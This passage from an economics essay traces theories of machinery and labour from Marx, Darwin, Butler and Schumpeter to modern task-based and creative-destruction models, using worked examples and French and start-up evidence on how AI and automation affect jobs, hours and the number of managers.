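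Marx picked these cases to make a point, so they do not show how often low wages kept employers from adopting machines. But the mines and the woollen mills are fairly good evidence that this happened, because in each, employers adopted machines after a law changed the cost of labour. Marx also saw, before Wicksell, that displaced workers push wages down in other trades and so make machines less worth buying there.

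### Labour time as a measure of wealth

Ten years before *Capital*, Marx expected machinery to have a more dramatic effect. His *Grundrisse* (1973), the English edition of notebooks he filled in 1857 and 1858, describes what happens when science and machines do most of the producing. Once direct labour stops being the main source of wealth, he wrote, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure". The worker steps to the side of the production process and oversees it. Marx concluded that production for exchange would then collapse.

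The cotton figures illustrate the claim about measurement. In 1700, anyone who knew how many hours a district spent spinning could roughly estimate how much yarn it made. By 1858, they could infer very little from the hours unless they also knew which machines the mills had.

Heinrich thinks Marx made a mistake here and had corrected it by the time he wrote *Capital*. Marx had assumed that machines would keep replacing direct labour without limit, but his later adoption rule sets a limit. He had also not yet distinguished labour as a particular activity, such as spinning, from labour as society's general measure of value. That measure includes the hours of labour that went into making the machine, so it can still apply even if hardly anyone works at a spindle. Nor was it clear why a difficulty in measuring value should cause capitalism to collapse. Heinrich traces this leap to the economic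 crisis of 1857, which Marx hoped would start a revolution but which soon ended.

Heinrich's account of how Marx's thinking developed is convincing, but his defence of labour as the measure of value helps only readers who accept Marx's theory of value. For anyone else, the labour-hour has become a poor guide to how much a business produces but remains a useful way to describe the size of a job. The research organisation METR, for example, rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. People still sell their work by the hour, so the hour needs a price.

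### The task model

Modern economists have kept the cost comparison but not the theory of value. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's papers of 2018 and 2019, on which Acemoglu and Johnson draw, treat production as a collection of tasks. If a person earns *w* an hour and completes *h* units of a task per hour, each unit costs *w*/*h*. If a machine rents for *r* an hour and completes *m* units per hour, each unit costs *r*/*m*. The employer uses the machine if it can do the task and *r*/*m* is lower than *w*/*h*. At the invoice firm, a clerk costs £10 per invoice, so the firm has software do the checking for £2 each. Clerks still handle disputes with suppliers if the software can't, or if using it would cost more.

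The model separates three effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines do work that people used to do. The productivity effect restores some of that demand, because cheaper goods sell in larger quantities and leave customers with money to spend elsewhere. The new-task effect raises demand because employers hire people for work that did not exist before.

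In a hypothetical economy, production requires ten tasks, and spending is always split equally among them. People do eight of the tasks and earn 80 per cent of the income. Machines then take over two more tasks, and output rises by 10 per cent. Later, two new tasks appear that only people can do.

| | Output | Tasks done by people | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £1,000 | 8 of 10 | £800 |
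| Displacement only | £1,000 | 6 of 10 | £600 |
| With the productivity effect | £1,100 | 6 of 10 | £660 |
| With the new tasks too | £1,100 | 8 of 12 | £733 |

If the number of workers stays the same, each produces 10 per cent more and earns 17.5 per cent less after the productivity effect. An employer sets pay by what one more worker would add. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that automation can raise output per worker without raising that amount, so pay may not rise with output per worker, even though economists often expect it to. In the example, output would have to grow by a third to restore the £800 without new tasks, and by a fifth with them.

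They consider new tasks the more powerful remedy, because new tasks raise labour's share of income while automation lowers it. But by their account, new tasks were not central to British industrialisation until the railways of the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850, two generations after the spinning mule. For managers, work such as checking the decisions of scheduling software would count as a new task, but it helps only if it takes more hours than the software saved.

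### Pay when computing can do everything

The task model leaves people with some tasks that machines cannot do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages when no such tasks remain. He sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the stock of computing power ("compute") keeps growing.

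Suppose that copying one hour of someone's work takes *α* units of compute, and that a unit of compute adds *A* pounds to output wherever the economy uses it. An hour of that person's work then adds as much as *α* more units of compute, so it is worth *α* × *A* pounds. No employer will pay more, because the machine would be cheaper. If a person can do several kinds of work, the kind that takes the most compute to copy sets the limit. Marx and Restrepo both compare the worker's wage with the machine's cost. Marx's employer refuses the stone-breaking machine because the labourer is cheap, and Restrepo's worker cannot earn more than the machine would cost.

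Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and making decisions, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or customer support, can stay the same size without slowing growth. People may remain the only ones doing some of it, but at wages below the ceiling, since otherwise it would pay to automate that too. Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow with compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

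Restrepo argues that AI would not reduce workers' total wages. If a group of people moved to a zone without AI and carried on producing as before, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so their pay outside the zone must be at least as high. The proof covers only total wages, so wages for a particular skill can still fall. Wages change smoothly if a shortage of compute holds automation back, but if the obstacle is inventing the method, pay can drop suddenly when a machine takes over a worker's last protected task.

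Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. The zone argument compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. They cite evidence that wages fall when automation takes the most expert part of a job. The owners of compute might also gain enough political power to change how income is shared, in which case wages need not match what workers contribute. Scarce minerals could limit growth too, although Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of other scarce things.

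Thompson and colleagues also doubt that machines can copy some kinds of work at any price. Restrepo argues that enough computing makes up for a missing human touch, as when a tireless AI therapist is always available. Thompson and colleagues answer that nobody would value sport in the same way without human athletes. Similarly, if employers, courts and staff insist that a person answer for a decision, the cost of a machine would not limit what that part of a manager's work is worth.

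### An hour of a manager's time

A manager who earns £50,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work costs about £28 an hour, ignoring taxes and pensions. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ a second and rents for £2 an hour, and if matching a brain's speed is enough to match its work, then doing an hour of her work would take between 10 and 1,000 chips and cost between £20 and £2,000. Her hourly pay is near the bottom of that range, so it is unclear from these rough figures whether the ceiling already applies to her.

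Most of her tasks would need far less than a whole brain. Suppose settling a dispute between two employees needs 100 chips, the middle estimate, and office work needs a few at most.

| An hour of her work on | Chips needed for an hour | Cost at £2 a chip | Cost at 20p a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rota | half of one | £1 | 10p |
| Reports on the team's results | 2 | £4 | 40p |
| Disputes | 100 | £200 | £20 |

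At £2 a chip, her employer gives the rota and the reports to software and keeps her for disputes. The ceiling on her pay is £200 an hour, too high to affect her. If the price falls to 20p, the ceiling falls to £20, and she will have to take a pay cut or lose the work. In practice she might be worse off sooner, because a firm with few disputes doesn't need someone to settle them forty hours a week.

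How soon this happens depends mainly on the price of computing. Thompson and colleagues report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. If the price of computing fell by 8 per cent a year, a cost of £200 would take about 24 years to fall below £28, and a cost of £2,000 would take about 51. If the price halved every year, they would take three and seven years, and the disagreement about the brain would matter little.

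Other evidence points to faster change. The same researchers estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, which is equivalent to roughly tripling compute every year. In October 2025 they still judged that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more to do with AI than with people. At that rate of improvement, this could change within a few years.

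### The length of the working day

The discussion so far has assumed that weekly working hours stay fixed. John Stuart Mill doubted that machines had given anyone more time off, and Marx thought they would lengthen the working day. A mill full of machinery is expensive to leave idle. The cotton manufacturer Ashworth told Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless. Marx added that a better machine might appear before the owner had recovered his money. Running a machine sixteen hours a day for seven and a half years produces as much as running it eight hours a day for fifteen, but the owner gets his money back in half the time.

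Marx described how long working days provoked laws to limit them, after which employers sped up the machines and made each hour more intense. Ten concentrated hours might then contain as much labour as twelve slack ones, because counting labour-hours does not measure their intensity.

In his hopeful 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might work a fifteen-hour week, because they would be rich enough to want little more. Incomes have grown about as much as he expected, and hours have fallen a long way, but not that far. Marx's spinners worked sixty hours a week, and full-time workers in the industrial countries of 1870 worked roughly 3,000 hours a year. The average in most rich countries is now somewhere between 1,300 and 1,800, partly because more people work part-time. A fifteen-hour week would make a working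 year of only about 700. Mill's doubt therefore does not hold for the whole period since he wrote, though laws and trade unions, as well as machines, shortened hours.

The case of a single worker makes it easier to see why people do not stop work earlier. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. If she used to earn £200 a day, she can now earn it in two hours. But a third hour would bring in £100 where it once brought in £20, so she gives up five times as much money for each hour she rests. She is also richer, which makes rest more attractive, and we cannot tell from theory alone whether she will work more or less. If all her competitors have the same tool and clients cut their rates by 80 per cent, she must again work ten hours to earn £200.

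The evidence since ChatGPT's release points towards longer hours. Harford describes research on technology workers who felt far more productive with generative AI, took on more work and chose to work longer. On reflection, some felt "busier, more stretched, or less able to fully disconnect". The researchers observed this group of enthusiasts closely, but their observations don't show how the workers' hours would have changed without AI.

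Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used a much larger source, the diaries Americans fill in for the government's time-use survey. Their sample was one day's diary from each of 124,385 people outside the technology sector between 2004 and 2023. To measure how exposed an occupation was to AI, they had a language model compare its list of tasks with about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, workers in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking added 3.75 hours a week relative to those a quarter of the way up. Over the full twenty years the gap between two such occupations was 2.25 hours, and about half of that remained when the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time.

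The 3.75-hour figure is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. It is more than a tenth of the sample's average of 35.2 hours worked, and the diaries stop at the end of 2023, thirteen months after the launch. Exposure to patents is also different from using AI at work. In 2023, office life was still changing after the pandemic, which could have affected the same occupations.

The variation in how much hours grew is more convincing than the average. Hours grew most where workers had few employers to choose from and firms faced strong competition, the conditions in which the programmer's clients would cut her rates. After the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours also grew more in jobs that people could do from home and software could monitor. Computer and information systems managers and management analysts were among the occupations most exposed to AI, and among those the researchers expected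 it to assist.

Jiang and colleagues found little sign that people were working longer to cover for dismissed coworkers, but longer hours can themselves reduce the number of jobs. If each clerk at the invoice firm worked 3.75 hours more a week, the original 400 hours of work would employ only a little over nine clerks instead of ten.

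## Darwin, Butler and Schumpeter on economic change as selection

Marx considers a single employer choosing between a machine and the workers it would replace, but the employer's rivals are making the same choice. An employer who keeps his clerks may lose his customers to a firm that bought the software, and then his clerks lose their jobs even though he never bought a machine. After 1859, several writers described this kind of change using ideas from Darwin, whose theory explained how new forms of life spread at the expense of old ones.

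### Darwin on near relatives

Darwin started from the facts that living things vary and that more are born than can survive. Those that happen to have helpful variations leave more offspring, which inherit the variations, and over many generations this natural selection produces new species. Food and space are limited, so as new species spread, older ones become rarer and some die out.

Darwin argued that the forms most like a newcomer suffer most from it. Varieties of one species have nearly the same structure and habits, so they need the same things and compete hardest. In all six editions of the *Origin*, which Darwin Online prints side by side, he wrote that each new variety "will generally press hardest on its nearest kindred, and tend to exterminate them". He saw the same thing on farms, where people do the selecting and new breeds of cattle and sheep replace older ones.

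Darwin doubted that any region was fully stocked with species, so he thought a new species could establish itself without displacing another. At the Cape of Good Hope, where more plant species crowded together than anywhere else, foreign plants had settled without driving out any native species, as far as anyone knew. A new product can likewise succeed without displacing an existing one if it meets a want that nothing met before.

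### Marx's missing history of technology

In a footnote to *Capital*, Marx credited Darwin with interesting people in "Nature's Technology", meaning how plants and animals came to have the organs that keep them alive. He suggested that the tools and machines people use to stay alive deserved a history too. He thought this history should be easier to write, because people made their own history but not nature's. He expected it to show how little any eighteenth-century invention owed to a single person.

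Marx himself noted some of the evidence. Early power-looms were mostly wooden and looked like the hand-looms they replaced. Before the modern locomotive, somebody tried to build one with two feet, which it lifted in turn like a horse. Designers gave up the shapes inherited from older tools only after the science of mechanics had advanced.

The locomotive's feet fit Darwin's theory well, but their disappearance fits it less well. Unlike a species, which can only modify what it has inherited, an engineer can discard a design and start again from mechanical principles.

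### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, emigrated from England to New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he obtained the *Origin* soon after he arrived and in 1862 published an anonymous dialogue for and against it. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

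1. Machines have developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and they have done so far faster than animals or plants.
2. Machines descend from one another as species do. Some still carry useless parts that reveal their ancestry. The watch descends from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.
3. "Subservience to the use of man" decides which machines survive, as natural selection does among living things.
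4. People keep making machines more self-regulating, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to the human race.
5. More people every day spend their lives tending machines.
6. Machines will therefore end up supreme, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler thought machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Some of this is a joke, and he also claims that eating meat has made farm animals happier, but his argument is clear enough to test.

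Butler's argument breaks down between its third step and its last. If a machine spreads only when it is useful to people, then selection favours useful machines, just as breeders favour cows that give more milk. Centuries of breeding have not given cows power over people. Butler needs the fourth step, self-regulation, to close the gap, but an employer pays for a self-regulating machine because it saves him an attendant, and Butler does not explain in his letter how such a machine would come to have purposes of its own.

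Butler's claim about tending machines was half right when he made it. Textile mills had drawn in hundreds of thousands of people, because the output of cloth grew faster than the labour per yard fell. In farming, the opposite happened. Marx found that in 1861 no more than 1,205 agricultural labourers in England and Wales worked with agricultural machines and steam-engines, while 1,034 people made agricultural machines.

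Butler's argument is stronger if "man" is divided into the employer, who usually chooses the machine, and the worker, who tends it. A machine can serve the employer very well while serving the worker badly, as the sixteen-hour day in the mills showed. No single buyer can halt the process either, since rivals will undersell a mill owner who refuses a better machine. In this sense, people can lose control of which machines spread even though every machine has a willing buyer.

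Butler's reassurance that machines would treat people kindly holds only as long as the machines need people. Once they do not, Leontief's comparison of workers with farm horses applies. Butler saw that machines were already helping to make machines, but he thought it would be a very long time before they could do so alone.

Butler reused the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and recalled in a later preface that it was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier, after a professor persuaded them that machines would evolve until people merely served them. Another Erewhonian writer had answered that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so that a spade is a longer forearm. On this view machines have no interests, and the question is who owns these limbs, of which the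 rich have many more than the poor.

### Schumpeter's industrial mutation

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter applied the biological picture to firms and whole industries. In *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of a book first published in 1942, Schumpeter (1950) argued that capitalism never stands still, and that new goods, new methods of production and transport, new markets and new ways of organising a business keep it moving. He called the process "industrial mutation", adding "if I may use that biological term". He used the term creative destruction for the way this process destroys the old economic structure from within while creating a new one.

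Most economists of the time studied price competition between firms that sold similar goods in similar ways. Schumpeter thought this mattered less than competition from new kinds of business. If several small shops in a neighbourhood avoid cutting prices, one more small shop changes little, but a department store, chain store or supermarket can ruin them all. He compared the difference in force to that between bombarding a door and pushing it open.

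His examples also show that Darwin's "nearest kindred" in economics are businesses that sell to the same customers, even if they look and work quite differently, as a small grocer and a supermarket do. Schumpeter traced transport from the mail-coach to the aeroplane. The railway, which hardly resembles a coach, put mail-coach drivers out of work without automating the driving of horses. An occupation may therefore be in danger from a product that replaces none of its members' tasks.

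Schumpeter concluded that innovations need some protection from competition. If rivals could copy an innovation immediately, nobody would spend money on developing it. Patents, secrecy and even price agreements may speed up progress, he wrote, as brakes allow a motorcar to travel faster. His best case was aluminium, which one American company dominated. Between 1890 and 1929 the price fell to about 12 per cent of its starting level, or 8.8 per cent after adjusting for general price changes, and output rose from 30 tons to 103,400. If the lower price had been the only cause, the elasticity of demand would have been over three, but people were also richer by 1929 and aircraft needed the metal. Schumpeter could not show what competing firms would have done in the same decades, and he admitted that some restrictive practices do nothing but harm.

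Schumpeter also suggested measuring prices by the hours of labour it takes to earn the money for a given quantity of goods. Measured this way, with allowance for quality, the long-run fall in the price of manufactures seemed to him "truly impressive". Chapman and Marx had counted the hours that went into a pound of yarn, not the hours a buyer had to work to pay for it. The buyer's hours fall quickly only if wages keep up with productivity.

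Schumpeter argued that economists should judge economic change over decades or centuries, because a firm that seems wasteful at one moment may be making later progress possible. This is a fair point about output, but it helps workers little, since a working life lasts four or five decades and gains averaged over a century may come too late for them.

### The entrepreneur as office worker

Later in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter made a prediction about the people who lead businesses. The prediction could be right even if his theory of creative destruction were wrong, and vice versa.

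An entrepreneur, in Schumpeter's sense, need not invent anything or own the money. The entrepreneur's job is to get new things done, such as building a railway or making a success of a particular kind of sausage. Schumpeter thought this was hard because new things lie outside the routine that everyone understands, and because other people resist them by refusing to lend or buy, or even by attacking the person responsible. Few people have the confidence to go ahead anyway.

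He believed that both difficulties were fading. Teams of trained specialists were turning out improvements to order, firms could calculate what an earlier generation had to guess, and customers no longer objected to products for being new. So "bureau and committee work" was replacing individual action. He compared the entrepreneur with the general, whose presence Napoleon's soldiers had to feel on the battlefield. The modern commander was becoming "just another office worker", and not always one who was hard to replace.

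Schumpeter predicted that large bureaucratic firms would push out the entrepreneur, and that salaried managers and specialists would take over from the founder. He also expected profits to shrink towards ordinary salaries for administration, and capitalism to give way to some form of socialism.

Schumpeter argued that a leader becomes replaceable when other people can turn the leader's judgement into a routine. In 1942, organisations ran their routines with clerks, committees and layers of managers. If software can run those routines, the same argument applies to much of the administration that was supposed to take the entrepreneur's place. The argument does not cover the manager's responsibility, which Schumpeter counted as part of the old entrepreneur's role and did not reassign to anyone.

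### The Aghion and Howitt model

Schumpeter used hardly any mathematics. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put creative destruction into equations in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their model, some people make goods and others do research. Innovations arrive at random. If each researcher has a chance *λ* of succeeding in a year, *n* researchers produce *λn* innovations a year on average. Each innovation raises productivity by the same proportion.

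The firm that succeeds gets a patent and becomes the only seller of the best version, earning a profit *π* every year. Its monopoly is temporary because other firms can study the invention and try to improve on it. When one of them succeeds, it takes over the profit and the incumbent gets nothing.

The value *V* of such a monopoly follows from a comparison with money in the bank. Someone who sold it for *V* would earn interest of *rV* a year. Someone who keeps it earns *π* a year but runs a yearly risk *λn* of losing the whole of *V*. The two choices are equally good when *rV* = *π* − *λnV*, which gives

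*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λn*).

The top of the fraction is the reward for innovating, and *λn* in the bottom is the risk of being displaced by the next innovator. Suppose the profit is £1 million a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and each innovation raises output by 10 per cent.

| Innovations a year | Average time before replacement | Value of the monopoly | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
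| None | never | £20 million | none |
| One in ten years | 10 years | £6.7 million | about 1% a year |
| One in two years | 2 years | £1.8 million | about 5% a year |

The economy grows faster when incumbents are replaced more often. But frequent innovation also makes each monopoly less valuable, so firms that expect a lot of research in the future will pay for less of it now. This keeps innovation from speeding up without limit.

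The model also explains why the newcomer is usually an outsider. An incumbent with a profit of £1 million a year who invents a product worth £1.1 million a year gains only £100,000, because the new product replaces the old one. An outsider gains the whole £1.1 million, of which £1 million comes from the incumbent. Economists call this transfer business stealing. Because the outsider has no reason to consider the incumbent's loss, firms may do more research than is good for society. They may also do too little, since later innovators build on a discovery without paying for it.

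Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this theory. The other half went to Joel Mokyr, the historian who gave a mild interpretation of Ricardo's chapter on machinery.

In the 1992 model the loser is the owner of the old patent. His workers are interchangeable with everyone else's and find new jobs at once at the going wage, so the model assumes the re-employment that compensation theorists tried to prove. Aghion and Howitt dropped that assumption in *Growth and Unemployment* (1994), where a dismissed worker has to search for a job. Faster growth then gives firms more reason to open new positions, but it also makes existing positions obsolete sooner, so unemployment can rise or fall.

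### Adopters and their competitors

If business stealing is common, firms that buy machines may add jobs while their competitors lose them. France has unusually good records for checking this. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French firms. Only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for 20 per cent of manufacturing employment. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9 per cent, according to MIT News, and their wages rose modestly. Yet a 20-percentage-point rise in an industry's robot use was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in its employment.

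Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 200 of them at firms that adopt robots, and that these percentages are simple changes in the number of jobs. The adopters grow to about 222 workers while the industry shrinks to 968, so the other firms must shrink from 800 to 746. Someone who visited only the adopters would count 22 new jobs and miss the 54 lost elsewhere. If those 54 were front-line workers in teams of seven, like those in the warehouse company, seven or eight team leaders at firms that never bought a robot would also lose their teams.

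These are associations. Firms may buy robots because they are already winning customers, in which case they would have grown anyway. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, addressed part of this problem by studying French manufacturing firms that import machinery, using records from 1995 to 2017. When a foreign machine-maker gained market share in other European countries, they took it as a sign that its machines had become better or cheaper. This gave French firms that already bought from that supplier a reason to automate that was unrelated to their own sales.

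Firms that automated for this reason employed about 3.6 per cent more workers when they raised their use of automation technology by 10 per cent, and their sales grew at about the same rate. Wages did not measurably change, though labour's share of the value the firm added fell. Competitors' employment fell, as in the robot study.

The two teams disagree about the industry as a whole. Aghion and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in an industry's automation raised its employment by about 9 per cent. The figure was nearer 6 per cent when they counted only firms present throughout the period, so a good part of the growth came through firms entering and leaving. The effect on employment was significant only in industries that faced above-average competition from imports. They suggest that French firms in open industries take customers from foreign rivals, while those in sheltered industries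 take them from other French firms.

This partly reconciles the results, as does the fact that Acemoglu and colleagues studied only robots, over five years. National studies are also limited in what they can prove, because French data count the jobs that a French factory wins from an Italian one but not the jobs lost in Italy. The same caution applies to *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), which compared commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. Zones with more investment in modern machinery gained both jobs and higher wages, but these figures include only the effects on local competitors, not on those elsewhere in the country.

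The evidence on AI is more recent. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compares French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with firms that did not. The adopters were already larger and more productive, and their employment and sales grew further after adoption. The researchers' summary on interest.co.nz adds that demand rose even for accountants, telemarketers and secretaries, whom other studies had classed as easy to replace.

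The effect of AI on employment depended on how firms used it. Firms that adopted it for digital security added staff, while those that adopted it for administrative processes reduced employment somewhat. The second result is more relevant to managers, whose rotas, approvals and reports are administrative processes. But this was all before ChatGPT, with narrower tools. Comparing adopters with other firms can also mislead if the adopters are taking the others' customers, because part of the gap between them is then the other firms' decline.

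### Start-ups with few managers

New firms can also change how many managers an industry employs. An established company that wants fewer managers has to reorganise and dismiss people, while a start-up can just not hire them. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American start-ups built around AI with other start-ups of the same age in the same industry. Their sample included nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up investor Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed start-ups. The AI-based firms had 25 per cent fewer employees. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower, and their share of engineers was 13 per cent higher. Their hierarchies were half a level of seniority flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly as the other start-ups.

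The two reductions multiply. If an ordinary start-up has 40 employees, including six managers, its AI-based equivalent has 30 employees, including about four managers. The number of managers falls by more than a third.

Kim and Koning think the main cause is the product. A firm that sells AI which does the customer's bookkeeping needs fewer bookkeepers of its own, and so fewer people to manage them. Giving existing staff AI tools seems to matter less. Kim and Koning did not randomly assign firms to use AI, and founders who choose AI may prefer small teams anyway. Valuations are also investors' forecasts, and some of these firms may need many more managers once they have thousands of customers to serve.

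The number of executives who found a firm has changed only slightly. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese company registrations to compare areas with much and little AI expertise before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the high-expertise areas, new firms started with an average of 0.016 fewer executives, when the usual team is about two. That is one fewer executive for about every sixty new firms, nearly all of them small. At this stage, AI seldom replaces all of one person's work.

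UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI Is Changing How Startups Scale* (2026) describes research which found that start-ups more exposed to generative AI grew with less payroll, and that investors backed more companies with smaller sums. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, summarised the result as "not more jobs, but more firms". This fits poorly with Schumpeter's forecast that bureaucracy would displace the entrepreneur, because in these data there are more founders and fewer administrators. However, the new firms employ very few people, so they cannot yet have reversed eighty years of growth in large organisations.

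Entrants could still reduce the number of managers. In a hypothetical industry with 10,000 employees, 15 per cent of them managers, AI-based entrants win two-fifths of the business. They need 25 per cent fewer people for the same output, and their share of managers is 15 per cent lower, as in Kim and Koning's comparison.

| | Employees | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Established firms afterwards | 6,000 | 900 |
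| Entrants | 3,000 | about 380 |
| Total afterwards | 9,000 | about 1,280 |

The industry has lost 10 per cent of its jobs and nearly 15 per cent of its managers. The established firms have only shrunk, and none has changed its structure or replaced a manager with software. If a survey asked them whether AI had replaced any managers, they could all truthfully answer no. The example assumes that the entrants sell nothing new. If they, like Darwin's foreign plants at the Cape, also served customers nobody had served before, the total could rise.

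### Copying, and what happens to the people

Selection explains well why jobs can disappear from firms that made no decision about machines, but it works less well when firms can copy each other. A species cannot acquire a rival's traits, but a large insurer can buy the software its new competitor uses and remove a layer of managers in one reorganisation. The French adopters of robots and AI were mostly large existing firms. Darwin offers a partial parallel, since he thought common species more likely than rare ones to produce favourable variations. But he was describing chance and inheritance, while these firms had bigger budgets and people whose job was to look for improvements. The number of managers in established firms falls through announced cuts, which researchers can count, if those firms copy quickly, and through the loss of customers if they copy slowly.

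Darwin's theory also does not cover what happens to people who outlive their firm. A variety dies out only when all its members are dead, whereas the staff of a closed firm look for other work. Marx quoted a factory inspector's report of 1856 on wool-combing, which combers had done by hand, mostly in their own cottages, until machines moved it into factories. Many hand-combers found work there, but the factories combed so much more wool per person that a very large number did not. The theory accounts for the end of cottage combing, but finding out what became of the combers required an investigation.

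Schumpeter briefly considered the people who would lose their jobs. He saw no point in preserving an obsolete industry for ever, but he wanted an "orderly retreat" rather than a sudden collapse, because a slower decline would cause less unemployment. For a manager in a shrinking firm, such as a 55-year-old area manager at a bakery chain, extra time is useful mainly if other firms are hiring people like them, and it is not obvious that the new entrants are. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* describes the startups' recruits as disproportionately senior, male, from elite universities and based in Silicon Valley.

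## What theory says about managers, from Babbage to models of hierarchy

A manager who loses a job in a shrinking firm needs another organisation to hire them. How many managers an organisation employs depends on what they do for it, and economic writers have disagreed about that since the early factories. Charles Babbage made one of the earliest detailed estimates of how a machine would change an organisation with several ranks.

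### Babbage's three tiers

In the 1790s the French government ordered a set of mathematical tables, and the engineer Gaspard de Prony directed the work. The tables filled seventeen folio volumes, and the table of logarithms alone contained about eight million figures. Babbage described the project in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy to show how much labour his own calculating engine would have saved.

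Prony could employ people who knew little mathematics because most of the work was addition. The formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which Babbage used to try out his engine, shows why. For *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The steps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, each 2 larger than the one before. Anyone who has the first number, the first step and the constant 2 can continue the table by adding. With logarithms the method is only approximate, so somebody better trained has to supply fresh starting numbers at intervals, which Prony set at two hundred entries.

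| Tier | Work | People | With Babbage's engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Choosing the formulae | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Skilled calculators | Working out starting numbers, checking results | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 at first, then fewer |
| People doing sums | Adding and subtracting | 60 to 80 | A few superintendents |
| Total | | 72 to 94 | 12 |

Babbage wrote that the number of calculators would fall from 96 to 12. His tiers add up to 94 at most, and he did not account for the other two. The reduction is between 83 and 88 per cent, whichever total one uses.

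The engine would replace almost all of the bottom tier. Babbage first allowed for people to copy down its figures, but if it also set the type for printing, a few superintendents could run it. His total of twelve people leaves room for two to four superintendents. In one trial his small model produced 44 figures a minute, and at that rate an engine would finish the eight million figures in about 3,000 hours.

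The top tier also shrinks because Prony's mathematicians had already found and published the formulae, not because of the engine. For a new kind of table, Babbage would have needed all five or six mathematicians, for a total of about sixteen people.

The middle tier is the most interesting for managers. The engine could not work out starting numbers, so calculators were still needed, but perhaps fewer than the original seven or eight. Prony had set the interval between sets of starting numbers at two hundred entries to spare the people doing sums, and the length of a run mattered much less for a machine. Babbage thought the interval could be three or four times as long. The table for numbers from 10,000 to 200,000 would then need about 240 to 320 sets of starting numbers instead of 950. If the calculators' work fell in proportion, two or three people could do it. Checking would shrink too.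 If the last number on a page agreed with one worked out beforehand, the whole page was right, and if not, the engine could run the page again.

These calculators did some of a manager's work, since each gave out work to about nine people and judged the results. The engine would do none of the calculators' own calculations, but they would lose most of their managing work because the people below them would be gone. Babbage never finished the full engine, so twelve remained an estimate.

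### Paying for each grade of skill

Prony's arrangement also kept down the wage bill. Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, drew a general rule from cases like it. By dividing the work, an employer can buy for each process "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge" it requires. Economists now call this the Babbage principle. A needle temperer could earn eight to ten shillings a day, while somebody else would turn a wheel for sixpence. An employer who let the temperer turn the wheel would pay sixteen to twenty times too much for that work. Using a mathematician for simple sums wastes money in the same way.

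Babbage's principle applies directly to managers. If a manager who costs £28 an hour spends 600 hours a year on rotas and reports, that time costs her employer £16,800. An assistant on £14 an hour could do the same work for £8,400, so the employer gains by creating a lower rank. But dividing the work also isolates its simplest part, which a machine can most easily take over. Software that does the same 600 hours of work at £4 an hour costs £2,400, so the assistant's job lasts only until such software is available. In the same way, Babbage could plan a machine to replace Prony's lowest tier because Prony had already reduced that tier's work to addition.

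Babbage himself stated limits to the principle. Dividing work finely is profitable only if the product sells in large quantities, and it takes more capital. It also makes workers dependent. A parliamentary committee heard that watchmaking had 102 separate branches, and that an apprentice learned only his master's and needed further teaching to work in another.

### Ure, Nasmyth and Marx on supervision

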